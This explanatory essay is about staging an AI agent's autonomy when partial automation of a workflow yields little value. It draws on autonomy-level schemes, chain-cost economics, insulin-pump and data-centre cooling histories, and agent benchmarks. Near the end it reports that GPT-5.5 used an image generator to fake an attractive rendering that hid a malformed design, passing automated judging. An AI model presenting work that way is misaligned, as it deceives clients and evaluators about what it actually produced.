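# How to stage the autonomy of an AI system when only the complete workflow is useful

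## What does it mean that a workflow's steps have no value alone?

Staged autonomy means giving an AI system independence from human supervision gradually. An organisation lets the system suggest actions, then act with permission, then act alone, and reviews the system's record before each increase in autonomy. Such graded scales are older than today's AI agents (programs, usually built on a large language model, that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools). *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, traces the scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea work, and counts the SAE J3016 levels of driving automation among their descendants.

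Staging a system's autonomy depends on the early stages being worth running. For some work they are not, because the organisation gains nothing until the system runs the whole job without a person. Establishing whether a given piece of work is like that takes some care, and we first need to define a few terms.

A workflow, or chain, is an ordered series of steps that ends in a result somebody wants. Each step after the first uses the output of the one before. A step is the smallest piece of the workflow that it makes sense to hand to a person or a machine. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) defines automation broadly enough to include a machine taking over a single task, or even one link between two tasks.

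Autonomy is how far a system carries out steps without a person doing, approving or checking them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it in nearly the same way and treats it as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that has to ask before every action has much less autonomy than one that can only call a calculator but does so all day in the background, unwatched. An organisation can therefore increase a system's autonomy without changing the model.

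A stage is a period of deployment with a fixed degree of autonomy, and it ends with a decision to widen, keep or withdraw that autonomy. Promotion is the decision to widen it and move to the next stage, which in practice means removing a safeguard, such as a signature, a second reader or a cap on the number of cases.

### Two published schemes

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate each level with the same request, for an account of how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. A collaborator divides the plan with the agent and can take over any part of it. When the user is a consultant, the agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise, and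 the user can pause it or request changes. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

The user ends up with a report at each of these levels, but does less of the work as the level rises. The scheme suits office work well because the user gets something from running the agent at every level.

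In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), Weber and Taneja, who both work at the company Pheo, point out that taxonomies like this one describe the levels but not how to move between them. Under their rule, an agent cannot promote itself. Each increase in autonomy requires evidence of competence at the particular skill and a recorded human authorisation, while demotion is automatic when quality drops.

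One scheme for staging autonomy comes from software delivery, where teams release new versions of a program several times a day. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) places agents at the points where engineers would otherwise decide whether a failed test matters or whether to withdraw a bad release. It gives those agents four tiers of trust, with numeric criteria for promotion.

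| Tier | What the agent may do | Example | Needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, observational | Recommend only | Suggest which failed tests matter | Nothing |
| T1, approval-gated | Act once a person approves | Propose withdrawing a release | 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations |
| T2, narrow autonomy | Act alone within set bounds | Withdraw a trial release that reaches at most 20% of traffic | 90% agreement with approvers over 50 actions |
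| T3, conditional full autonomy | Act alone, under continuous audit and with a kill switch | Extend a release to all users | 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments |

Baqar and colleagues offer these percentages without a derivation. In their case study, a web dashboard with about 5,000 concurrent sessions, the agents spent two weeks at T0, two at T1 and four at T2, and the schedule did not include T3. The reported gains deserve little weight, because Baqar and colleagues describe the results as anonymised or simulated and their table and text disagree. The time from code change to release falls from 4.8 to 3.6 hours in the table, but from 5.2 to 3.4 in the text. The scheme still shows clearly what promotion on evidence would look like.

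Other ladders differ mainly in their names and in what they measure. The ladder in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) is for agents that repair computer networks. It runs from advice to self-improvement and requires sustained performance on four measures, including how often the system has to reverse its own actions. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) advises most companies to start with agents that only retrieve and summarise information, or that prepare actions for a person to approve.

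People also give AI systems more autonomy without following any scheme. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. The news site The Decoder reported that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users do so more often.

### What a stage is for

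A stage in any of these schemes normally produces enough value to justify running it, provides evidence for the next promotion, and limits the harm the system can do in the meantime. In T1, a single proposal to withdraw a release does all three. The engineer who receives it doesn't have to put one together. The engineer's yes or no adds one observation towards the fifty that T2 requires. And a bad proposal has no effect unless the engineer approves it.

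The evidence is only as good as the engineer's attention. Weber and Taneja warn that a low rate of corrections can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped looking. On harm, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which depends on how the system is designed, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. Requiring a signature makes a wrong payment less likely, but it doesn't make the money easier to recover.

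*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) shows how well the arrangement works when each stage is useful. It adapts the five user roles to agents that turn satellite images into maps for disaster response. At the lowest level, the agent finds usable images. At the next, it drafts a map, such as a flood map, that an analyst corrects. At higher levels, it runs longer workflows with checkpoints and then produces a map ready for release. For each level, the paper gives an example of something an emergency service could use and a test the agent must pass to reach that level. Agents move up one level at a time and drop back if they fail. Based on twelve published benchmark studies, the paper concludes that current evidence justifies only the lowest two levels.

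A disaster-mapping service can accept a verdict that the evidence doesn't yet justify more autonomy, because even if it stays on the second rung for years, it still gets a draft map every time a river floods. If a workflow's lower rungs are worthless, the same verdict would mean having no system at all, and the people in charge would be strongly tempted to overrate the evidence.

Official advice tends not to discuss whether each phase of a deployment is useful on its own. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends phased deployment to limit the initial risk until operators and users understand what the system cannot do. Continuous evaluation then guides whether to extend the system's scope or roll it back. That passage covers harm and evidence but not the value of each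 phase. The agencies presumably saw no need to discuss it, because they tell organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, where a modest amount of automation is often worth having.

AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP01 Design workflows in stages with incremental recovery*, a guidance page for people who build agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends ending a stage where the completed work has independent value, such as a parsed document or a validated query. If the stage leaves a "half-built artifact that is useless on its own", then "the boundary is in the wrong place". AWS wrote this about crash recovery, so that a long workflow that fails halfway can restart from the last piece of finished work instead of from the beginning. The rule also applies reasonably well to stages of autonomy, provided that a better boundary exists. It doesn't help an organisation if every safe stopping point before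 the end of the workflow leaves nothing useful.

### Useless outputs and useless automation

The complaint that a workflow's steps "have no value alone" can be about outputs or about automation. As a complaint about outputs, it means that nobody would want the result of step three if work stopped there. As a complaint about automation, it means that nobody would be better off if an AI system did step three and people did everything else.

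Many steps produce output that is worthless on its own, but automating them can still save a firm money. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which a firm must complete every step in a chain to get any output. It gives the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The fetched data alone is worth nothing to the manager who asked the question. But if an AI tool fetches it and the data scientist does the rest, the firm saves some hours of work.

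Let *A* be the set of steps that the AI system runs while people do the rest, and let *v*(*A*) be the net gain over what happens today, after subtracting the cost of supervising the system. If a step's output is useless on its own, stopping there has zero value, but that doesn't determine *v*(*A*), because people still do the remaining steps. A workflow is all-or-nothing when *v*(*A*) is zero or less for every *A* that leaves out a step, and positive when *A* contains them all. The usual staging breaks down only in that case.

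A workflow's steps have no value alone only if a person's involvement at any single step destroys the whole gain from automation. When the gain is only speed, automating some of the steps usually still helps. In the pipeline of Baqar and colleagues, each human decision adds its own delay, so an agent that removes one delay shortens the total by that much. A deadline can eliminate this partial gain. If an offer lapses after ten seconds and a person needs a minute to answer, one human step anywhere in the chain loses the offer, however fast the other steps are. Working hours have the same effect, because a night-time process with one human step has to wait until morning. Sometimes a person is present but can't take over, as when an aircraft lands itself in fog too thick for the pilot to see the runway.

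"No value" is also imprecise, since it may mean a gain of exactly zero, a gain too small to bother with, or a loss. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which people and an AI system already divided the work. Showing people the system's predictions as well brought little further benefit, because they gave the predictions too little weight and put in less effort when the system looked confident. A company might accept such a small gain for the sake of the evidence.

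A stage in which the AI does nearly everything and a person checks all of it can take longer than doing the work without AI. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that workers who used AI as a help within their own way of working were 24.3% faster than workers without it, while those who handed over entire tasks were 17.7% slower because they spent their time reviewing and debugging the AI's drafts. Agents have improved since 2025 and the loss has probably shrunk, but reviewing and debugging their work still takes time.

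A stage can also be useful to one party but not to others. While a professional checks every decision, the operator (from here on, the organisation that runs the system, not Feng's user at the keyboard) may save nothing, and the user (the person the system serves) may wait just as long as before. Yet the stage may give a regulator what it wants, a record of how often the system was right before it acted alone. Such a record matters when the system renews prescriptions, as one does in Utah. People who call a stage worthless generally mean that it is worthless to the operator, who also pays for it.

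*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* describes many tasks as better suited to AI assistance, with a worker guiding or refining the result, than to full automation. Anyone who calls a workflow all-or-nothing is therefore claiming an exception, and ought to be able to explain what would be lost if a person took part in it.

### A freight desk at night

This example and its figures are invented. A freight company has shipments that change carriers overnight. When one misses its connection, an AI agent is meant to rebook it in five steps: notice the missed connection, find another carrier, check the price and the papers, book, and tell the customer. Booking closes at 5 a.m., and no staff are on duty until 8. Compared with leaving the shipment until morning, a correct booking saves $900, while a wrong one, for instance on a carrier that cannot legally take the goods, costs $6,000. The company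 has 40 missed connections a month.

If the agent got all 40 bookings right, the company would save $36,000 a month. The company breaks even when 900*p* = 6,000(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of bookings that are right, so *p* has to be at least 6,000/6,900, or about 87%. It ends the month $1,500 ahead with 35 right bookings out of 40, and $5,400 behind with 34.

If the company lets the agent run only the first three steps, the staff find a well-researched offer at 8 that lapsed three hours earlier. The company gains nothing, or loses slightly because someone has to read the offer. If the same desk worked during the day, those three steps would save a clerk the search in every case. The outputs are identical in both situations, and the only difference is whether someone is there to use them in time.

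Staff can tell the customer at 8 and most of the $900 is preserved, so only the first four steps of the chain are all-or-nothing. The boundary between booking and telling the customer is therefore the one that would satisfy the AWS rule. It doesn't help a cautious company, because booking is the step that changes something outside the system, and the agent has already risked losing $6,000 by the time it reaches that boundary.

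The published schemes work no better at night. The people in Feng's operator, collaborator, consultant and approver roles are all asleep, so nobody can sign off before the agent commits the company to a carrier. Under the tiers of Baqar and colleagues, the agent makes recommendations at T0 that nobody reads in time, and at T1 its requests for approval expire. The company first benefits at T2, where the agent books alone within set limits, which means it runs the whole workflow, including the final act, without a person.

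The evidence for that promotion is also missing. T2 requires 90% agreement with approvers over 50 actions, and there is no approver at night. Someone could mark the agent's proposals the next morning instead, but at 40 cases a month, it would take two months to collect the 30 recommendations that T1 requires and the 50 actions that T2 requires. During those months, the company would be paying for the agent and for someone to mark its work without rebooking any shipments.

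## Why can automating part of a chain gain nothing?

The freight desk gains nothing from automating half of its chain because nobody is awake to finish the rest. Partial automation can also be worthless when staff are available, because an error at one step can spoil good work at all the others, and a person who steps in needs time to check the work even when there is nothing to correct.

### Qualities that multiply

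Michael Kremer's 1993 paper, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models how one bad step can spoil the work done in the others. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As the essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains, Kremer multiplied the qualities of the steps instead of adding them. Output is *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ, so five steps at quality 0.9 give an output of 0.59, and a single step at zero reduces output to zero. How much an improvement to one step adds to output therefore depends on the other steps. Raising one step from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.5 if the other four are perfect, but only 0.03 if they are all at 0.5.

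*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. In the model, the worker has a fixed amount of time and does a task better with more time. They derive three results. Automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a firm can't judge tasks one at a time. Automation proceeds in jumps, and a firm may have to adopt several machines together even when their quality improves smoothly. Labour income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks people still do become more valuable.

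An invented example of a firm with two tasks shows how a bundle arises, meaning tasks that are worth automating only together. A worker who splits the day between the tasks achieves quality 1 on each, while a worker who spends the whole day on one achieves quality 2. Output is the product of the two qualities, each unit sells for $1, and each machine rents for $10. If the machines have quality 5, renting one raises output from 1 to 10, which doesn't cover its rent. Renting two raises output to 25, a gain of $24 for $20 of rent. The firm rents no machines if their quality is below about 4.6 and rents both if it is above that. Counting the wage the firm saves by automating both tasks would make renting both more attractive still.

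In the same model, partial automation can also raise output, because a worker who hands over one task has more time for the rest. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* calls this the focus effect. With five tasks and one machine, output rises as long as the machine reaches about 41% of the worker's original quality on that task. So multiplication can make a workflow all-or-nothing, but it doesn't always. The focus effect requires a worker who is present and can spend the saved time on another step, and the freight company's staff can't move their saved time to 3 a.m.

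Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds a similar reversal for a whole economy. If a task has two complementary parts and only people can do one of them, better machines make human work more valuable until the shortage of human work limits output. That limit disappears once machines can do both parts. Growiec's example is the bookseller Borders, which automated its inventory and invoicing and put a catalogue online, but lost to Amazon. Growiec describes Amazon as having automated the whole sale, although people still packed and delivered the books.

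The American telephone company AT&T is a better documented case of a firm that had to wait long after a machine could do its step before it could use the machine. According to *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2022), mechanical call switching dates from the 1880s, but AT&T began to replace its operators only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Operators had once made up over half its workforce, and their work was connected to nearly every other part of the business.

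### The price of a checkpoint

Demirer and colleagues account for the time people spend checking AI output. In their model, a step can run in one of three ways. A person can do it manually. In what they call an augmented step, AI does the work, but a person writes the request and checks the result. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes the output straight to another AI step. An automated step takes no human time, but it can exist only inside an AI chain, which is a run of consecutive AI steps where a person checks only the last one.

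If the check fails, the worker starts the AI chain again. With a success probability of *q*, an augmented step needs 1/*q* attempts on average. An AI chain succeeds only if every step in it does, so its expected cost in human time is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ),

where *t* is the time for one request and one check of the last step. Adding a step to the AI chain makes failure more likely but adds no checking time per attempt. Giving a step in the middle back to a person breaks the AI chain in two and creates another point at which somebody has to do or check work.

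Their main example has three steps, with time in arbitrary units:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to request and check once | AI success rate | Expected time with AI, checked on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is judged separately, the person should keep steps 1 and 2 and AI should take step 3, for a total of 35.4. Giving all three steps to AI as one chain lowers the total to 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. AI takes over step 2, even though it usually fails at it, because having a person do that step would interrupt the chain.

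The same formula shows what could happen to a firm that hands steps to AI one at a time, starting with step 3. Doing everything by hand takes 39 units. Handing over step 3 reduces the total to 35.4, but handing over step 2 as well raises it to 39.8. A manager who reviewed the project at that point would probably cancel it, even though handing over one more step would reduce the total to 15.6. The firm would do better to start with steps 1 and 2. If AI runs those two steps together, a person checks the result, and AI then does step 3 with its own check, the total is 16.7. This workflow is therefore not all-or-nothing, though it appears to be when the firm starts with step 3.

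In another example, Demirer and colleagues change only the order of four steps. Two are fairly easy for AI (8 units by hand, 6 to request and check, 70% success) and two are hard (6 by hand, 3.5 to request and check, 30% success). When easy and hard steps alternate, the lowest total is 28 units, with no AI. When the two easy steps come first, AI runs them as a pair and the total falls to about 24.2. Either easy step alone would take 8.6 units with AI against 8 by hand, but the pair takes 12.2 against 16 because one check covers both steps. Those two steps fit the definition of an all-or-nothing workflow exactly, with no deadline involved.

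The gains also arrive unevenly as AI improves. Demirer and colleagues model a two-step workflow and vary a single measure of AI quality from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and spends 14 units of time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step, and the time gradually falls to 10.3. Above 0.92, AI does both steps in one chain, and the time falls further, reaching 4 at a quality of 1. More than half of the total saving comes from the last 0.08 of improvement. Small savings at an early stage are therefore weak evidence about how much the complete chain would save.

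### What the job data show

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues used O*NET, the American government's catalogue of roughly 18,000 job tasks. They combined it with published ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up, and with Anthropic's data on which tasks people bring to its chatbot, Claude. O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order workers do them, so they had a language model arrange them. They also used 525 groups of business processes, with 13,482 steps whose order practitioners had recorded.

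AI-executed steps cluster. The average run of AI-executed steps is 1.45 steps long in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than random reshuffling produces. Among similar occupations or similar activities, AI is about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also does the task immediately before or after it. Whether AI does a task two places away makes no clear difference.

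Demirer and colleagues measure how scattered the AI-suitable steps are within a workflow. In the business processes, one standard deviation more scatter goes with a share of AI-executed steps 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In O*NET, the estimates have the same sign, but their size is only 0.01 to 0.09 and they can't be distinguished from zero. They suggest that the effect appears where the true order of the steps was recorded. That may be so, but the business-process data have their own weakness, because each step takes its AI labels from the most similar O*NET task, and only 4% of steps are labelled as done by AI.

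These are all correlations, and none measures whether partial automation saved money. An average run of 1.45 steps also means that more than half of the runs have only one step. People seem to find isolated AI steps worth using, which would be surprising if most office work gained nothing from partial automation.

### When the last step acts before anyone checks

The model is about labour costs, and some of its assumptions become dangerous if an organisation uses it to decide how much autonomy is safe. One is that a failed attempt wastes only the time needed to ask and check again. The AI chain that costs 15.6 succeeds in 26% of attempts, so the worker discards an average of 2.9 bad results for every good one. That is sensible for producing a report, but if the third step is a payment and the money leaves before the worker checks the result, the same arrangement makes nearly three wrong payments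 for every right one.

Checking before the third step, the arrangement that takes 16.7 units, changes this a great deal, leading to about one wrong payment for every nine right ones. If a wrong payment does damage worth even half a unit of working time, the earlier check has the lower total of time and damage. The formula for the cost of an AI chain doesn't show this because it has no term for damage.

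Demirer and colleagues also assume that the worker's check catches every failure, and that checking a report takes no longer when AI also did the analysis behind it. Both assumptions are optimistic. Someone who reads only the finished report may be unable to tell that the AI fetched last year's data. Suppose the checker misses one failure in ten. For a single step that succeeds 90% of the time, about 1% of the accepted results are wrong. For the three-step AI chain, which succeeds 26% of the time, 22% of the accepted results are wrong, because many more failures reach the checker.

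The remaining assumption is that failures are independent, both between steps and between attempts. An agent that misreads a customs form may well misread it again. If it always succeeds on half the cases and never on the other half, its average success rate is 50%. With independent failures, that rate would mean an average of two attempts per case, but here the worker needs only one attempt for half the cases and could retry the rest forever. Dependence between steps can help the organisation. Five steps that each succeed 95% of the time give a chain that succeeds 77% of the time if failures are independent, but up to 95% if the same cases cause the failures at every step. Multiplying the success rates of single steps therefore gives only an estimate of a chain's reliability, and a firm has to run whole cases to measure it.

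### The freight desk again

The freight desk gets no second attempt after a wrong booking. With $900 saved by a right one and $6,000 lost on a wrong one, it breaks even at about 87%. Assume that the five steps fail independently, are equally reliable, and that every failure ends in a wrong booking:

| Reliability of each step | Reliability of the chain | Result per case | Result per month (40 cases) |
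|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | −$660 | −$26,400 |
| 97% | 86% | −$75 | −$3,000 |
| 98% | 90% | +$240 | +$9,500 |
| 99% | 95% | +$560 | +$22,500 |

An agent that is right 95% of the time at each of the five steps loses the company $26,400 a month. It would break even at about 97.2% per step. If only one step improves from 95% to 98%, the company still loses about $490 a case, and it makes money only once four of the five steps reach 98%. This is bundled adoption in Gans and Goldfarb's sense, except that the bundle consists of reliability improvements instead of machines.

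The assumption that every failure ends in a wrong booking is pessimistic. An agent that finds no carrier, or can't read the papers, may stop and leave the shipment to wait until morning, as it does today. The company then only misses out on the $900 it hoped to save. If half of the failures at 95% per step led to a wrong booking, the desk would roughly break even. Teaching the agent to stop when something looks wrong could therefore be worth as much to the company as making each step more accurate, provided it doesn't also stop on cases it would have handled correctly.

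### Where partial automation is cheapest

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement and may well remain so permanently. In its model, a firm chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for. The cost of accuracy rises steeply near perfection, because each further gain takes more data, more training or a larger model. The labour saved grows only in proportion to the uncertainty the system removes. So the firm often chooses a system that is not accurate enough to work without people, and people handle whatever it leaves unresolved.

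The share of human time that the system saves is

*r* = (*H*_task − *H*_AI) / (*H*_task − *H*_req),

where *H*_task is the uncertainty before anyone has looked at the case, *H*_AI the uncertainty left after the system's answer, and *H*_req the uncertainty that remains when the work meets the normal human standard. Suppose a scan has sixteen equally likely explanations and a radiologist has to find the right one with certainty. A system that narrows them to four has done half the work, since going from sixteen to four removes as much uncertainty as going from four to one.

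The paper applies this model to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations, using a survey of 3,778 people who know the jobs. For a single firm that builds its own system, automation makes economic sense for about 11% of the pay that goes to those tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation.

The two papers differ mainly in how much work they assume it takes to bring a person in. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, human and machine effort are perfect substitutes. The radiologist takes over exactly where the system stopped, and the less uncertainty remains, the less time she needs. Demirer and colleagues assume a full check at every point where a person comes in. Suppose the scan takes her eight minutes without AI and the system cuts that to four. If she then spends five minutes checking that it was right to rule out the other twelve explanations, she needs nine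 minutes in total, one more than without AI.

The papers also treat the cost of AI differently. Running AI is free in the model of Demirer and colleagues, while the result in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* depends on the expense of the last few points of accuracy. When many firms share one system and the development cost is spread across a whole industry, high automation is worthwhile in that model too, with only a small share of the work left to people. A company that rents an agent from a large provider is closer to this situation than to that of a firm training its own.

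Neither model covers the freight desk, because both assume that a person is always available when needed. For work done in office hours, a company can find out which result applies by comparing how long staff take to complete cases that the AI system has half finished with how long they take to do cases from the start.

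## Can a partial chain be made worth having?

If a company finds half-finished cases worthless, a different part of the chain may still be worth automating. Before giving up on staging, the company can cut the chain at another point, find another user for an intermediate output, or accept a smaller benefit than it wanted. If any of these works, the early stages are worth their cost again.

The freight desk could try all three (the figures are again invented). Splitting the workflow between checking a carrier and booking it fails because that point comes in the middle of the night. But some shipments are already running late at 6 p.m., and if the agent flags those, a clerk can rebook them before going home. Catching 10 of the 40 monthly cases this way would save up to $9,000, less the cancellation fees for shipments that make their connection after all.

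For the other cases, the agent could list the failed connections each morning, along with alternative carriers that depart later that day. If the list saves 15 minutes per case, the company gains ten hours of work a month, worth perhaps $400. The manager who negotiates with carriers may also want the list, because it shows which carriers miss connections most often.

The list may also get some shipments onto a 9 a.m. truck that they would otherwise miss because the clerk was still searching. They would arrive later than with a night booking, but earlier than they do now. If the earlier arrival is worth $150 a shipment, the gain is at most $6,000 a month, a sixth of the $36,000 the company hoped for.

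### The insulin roadmap

Developers of automated insulin delivery have worked this way for almost two decades. People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin and must supply it for life. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, glucose so low that a person can lose consciousness. A complete artificial pancreas would measure glucose, work out a dose and pump it in, day and night, without the person doing anything.

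If that chain were split into measuring, calculating and dosing, a device that did only the first two would recommend doses to someone who is asleep. The charity JDRF, then called the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation, instead divided the work into six stages according to what the system may do to the insulin supply. *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* dates this roadmap to 2009, and *New technologies for diabetes*, a 2012 review, lists the stages.

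| Stage | What the system does without the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stops insulin when glucose is low and the user doesn't respond to an alarm |
| 2 | Reduces or stops insulin when it predicts low glucose |
| 3 | Also adds insulin when it predicts high glucose |
| 4 | Controls insulin except at meals, when the user requests a dose (hybrid closed loop) |
| 5 | Controls all insulin (fully closed loop) |
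| 6 | Controls insulin and at least one other hormone |

Each of these stages runs from the sensor to the pump without anyone approving the action. The first product, Medtronic's MiniMed Veo, went on sale in 2009 and could automatically stop insulin but not add it. *Severe Hypoglycemia* describes how such a pump stops the basal insulin (the steady background supply) for up to two hours if the user ignores the alarm, and then resumes. Stopping insulin by mistake raises the person's glucose for a while, whereas a mistaken dose can be fatal. Medtronic could therefore sell the device before anyone trusted an algorithm to give more insulin.

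Predictive suspension followed in 2015 with Medtronic's 640G, and in 2018 with a pump from Tandem. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that both kinds of suspension significantly reduced hypoglycaemia compared with pumps and sensors without automation. Medtronic then skipped the third stage. Its 670G came out in the United States in 2017, and *Technology in the management of type 2 diabetes* identifies it as the first hybrid closed loop there. A 2017 conference report, *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose*, describes a study in which adolescents and adults who used the 670G at home spent more time in the target range than before. The study compared users with their own earlier readings, so part of the gain may have come from the extra attention people get in a trial.

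The same conference report suggested that a future model might remove the need to request doses at meals. Nine years later, most commercial systems are still hybrid, according to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review from July 2026. Meals are the main obstacle, because glucose from food rises faster than insulin from a pump can act, and a system that must first detect the meal delivers the insulin late.

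Small trials without meal announcements look promising. *Fully closed-loop systems* (2026) describes a camp where 16 adolescents with type 1 diabetes used an open-source system for three days in each of three modes. Their average time in the target range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in every mode, including the one in which they announced nothing. The trial was too small to detect a difference between the modes, and results from three days at a camp don't reliably predict results from a year at home.

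Researchers are also testing full automation in type 2 diabetes, where the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports a trial of 26 adults on dialysis in which a fully closed loop kept glucose in range 52.8% of the time, against 37.7% with the usual treatment. Glucose was too low for very little of the time with either treatment. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* (2026) describes a larger trial that aims to follow 244 adults for 26 weeks.

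Each product helped its users and gave the manufacturer experience with sensors and pumps in real bedrooms, which even the patient simulator accepted by the US regulator could not fully provide. But this experience didn't cover everything the next stage needed. A pump that can only stop insulin provides no evidence about increasing it, and a hybrid system never has to detect a meal that its user has announced. Users do misjudge carbohydrate or forget to announce meals, so the records of hybrid systems probably contain many unannounced meals.

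### Cooling at Google

Google's data centres needed no such redesign, because a system that only made recommendations was already useful. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and its AI company DeepMind built in 2016 to recommend settings for the cooling equipment. Managers decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the energy savings in those cooling systems at around 40%, the figure DeepMind itself had announced.

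In August 2018, Google said that the algorithm now controlled the cooling directly at several sites, though operators could still take over. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* attributes the change to feedback from data centre staff. Direct control improved efficiency by 12% at first and by around 30% after nine months, according to an article that MacSurfer reposted. All these figures come from Google and DeepMind. The reports give no common baseline, so the difference between 40% and 30% doesn't show that managers did better than the algorithm alone.

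The recommendations gave fairly good evidence of how the system would perform under direct control. They concerned the same buildings and equipment, and when a manager applied one, it actually saved energy or caused overheating. A manager was on duty to read them, and a good setting usually stays good for the few minutes that takes. The main gap was that nobody found out what the rejected recommendations would have done.

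### When a useful stage gives the wrong evidence

With both insulin and cooling, an instrument measures the result the same way whether or not a person is involved. Most office work has no such instrument. People judge an assistant by whether they like its drafts, while an autonomous system has to act correctly without anyone checking its work. A company that chooses a stage because it sells may therefore learn little about the full chain.

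Selling the stage can make this worse, because the company then improves what buyers notice. A clerk who uses the morning list will prefer three suggestions to one, and a doubtful suggestion to a blank. An agent that books alone has to choose one carrier and stop when it is unsure. Suppose the right carrier is among the three suggestions in 98% of cases, but at the top in only 80%. The clerk can quickly pick out the right one and is happy with the product. If the agent booked its top suggestion every night, it would gain $900 in 80% of cases and lose $6,000 in the rest, an average loss of $480 a case, or $19,200 a month.

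The clerk's satisfaction also hides the agent's errors. A clerk who picks the second suggestion has corrected the agent, but the company may count that only as another successful use of the list. Recording which suggestion the clerk picked would recover much of the lost evidence, but a team that is selling a list has little reason to do so unless somebody plans to automate the booking.

### Partial credit and whole projects

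Tests of AI agents differ in much the same way. Some give credit for each part of a task that the agent gets right, and others measure whether the finished work is acceptable.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research institute Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and marked the results against a rubric. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

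A rubric score of 65% doesn't determine how many tasks an agent can finish. That depends on whether failures coincide, as it does with the steps of a chain. With ten requirements per task, the agent could finish about 1% of tasks if failures are independent, or as many as 65% if the failures are all in the same tasks. An assistant that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save its user a good deal of time in either case, but for a system that works alone, the share of tasks it finishes is decisive.

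*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) scores AI agents on whole projects. It uses 240 jobs that freelancers had completed, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median job had taken a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. On Scale AI's current leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Claude Fable 5 leads with 15.8%, followed by Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The models in Epoch's tests are newer than any of these and would probably do better.

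The gap between 65% and 15.8% partly reflects different tasks and models. Whole-workflow scores can be much higher when the work is more routine. AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier, has agents carry out business workflows in simulated office systems. The score depends on the state in which the agent leaves those systems, according to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* that Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with 53.9%.

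The Remote Labor Index also allows a comparison of automated and human judging on the same projects. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics and found that work could satisfy every listed item and still fall below a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, later built an automated judge and set its threshold so that its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of about 3%. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive view of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see that the actual design was malformed.

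A company that sells drafts could make the same mistake. A rule of thumb for judging an agent's work by its appearance may work for one model and fail for the next, because the newer model's bad work looks better. Customer approval could then rise faster than the share of correct work.

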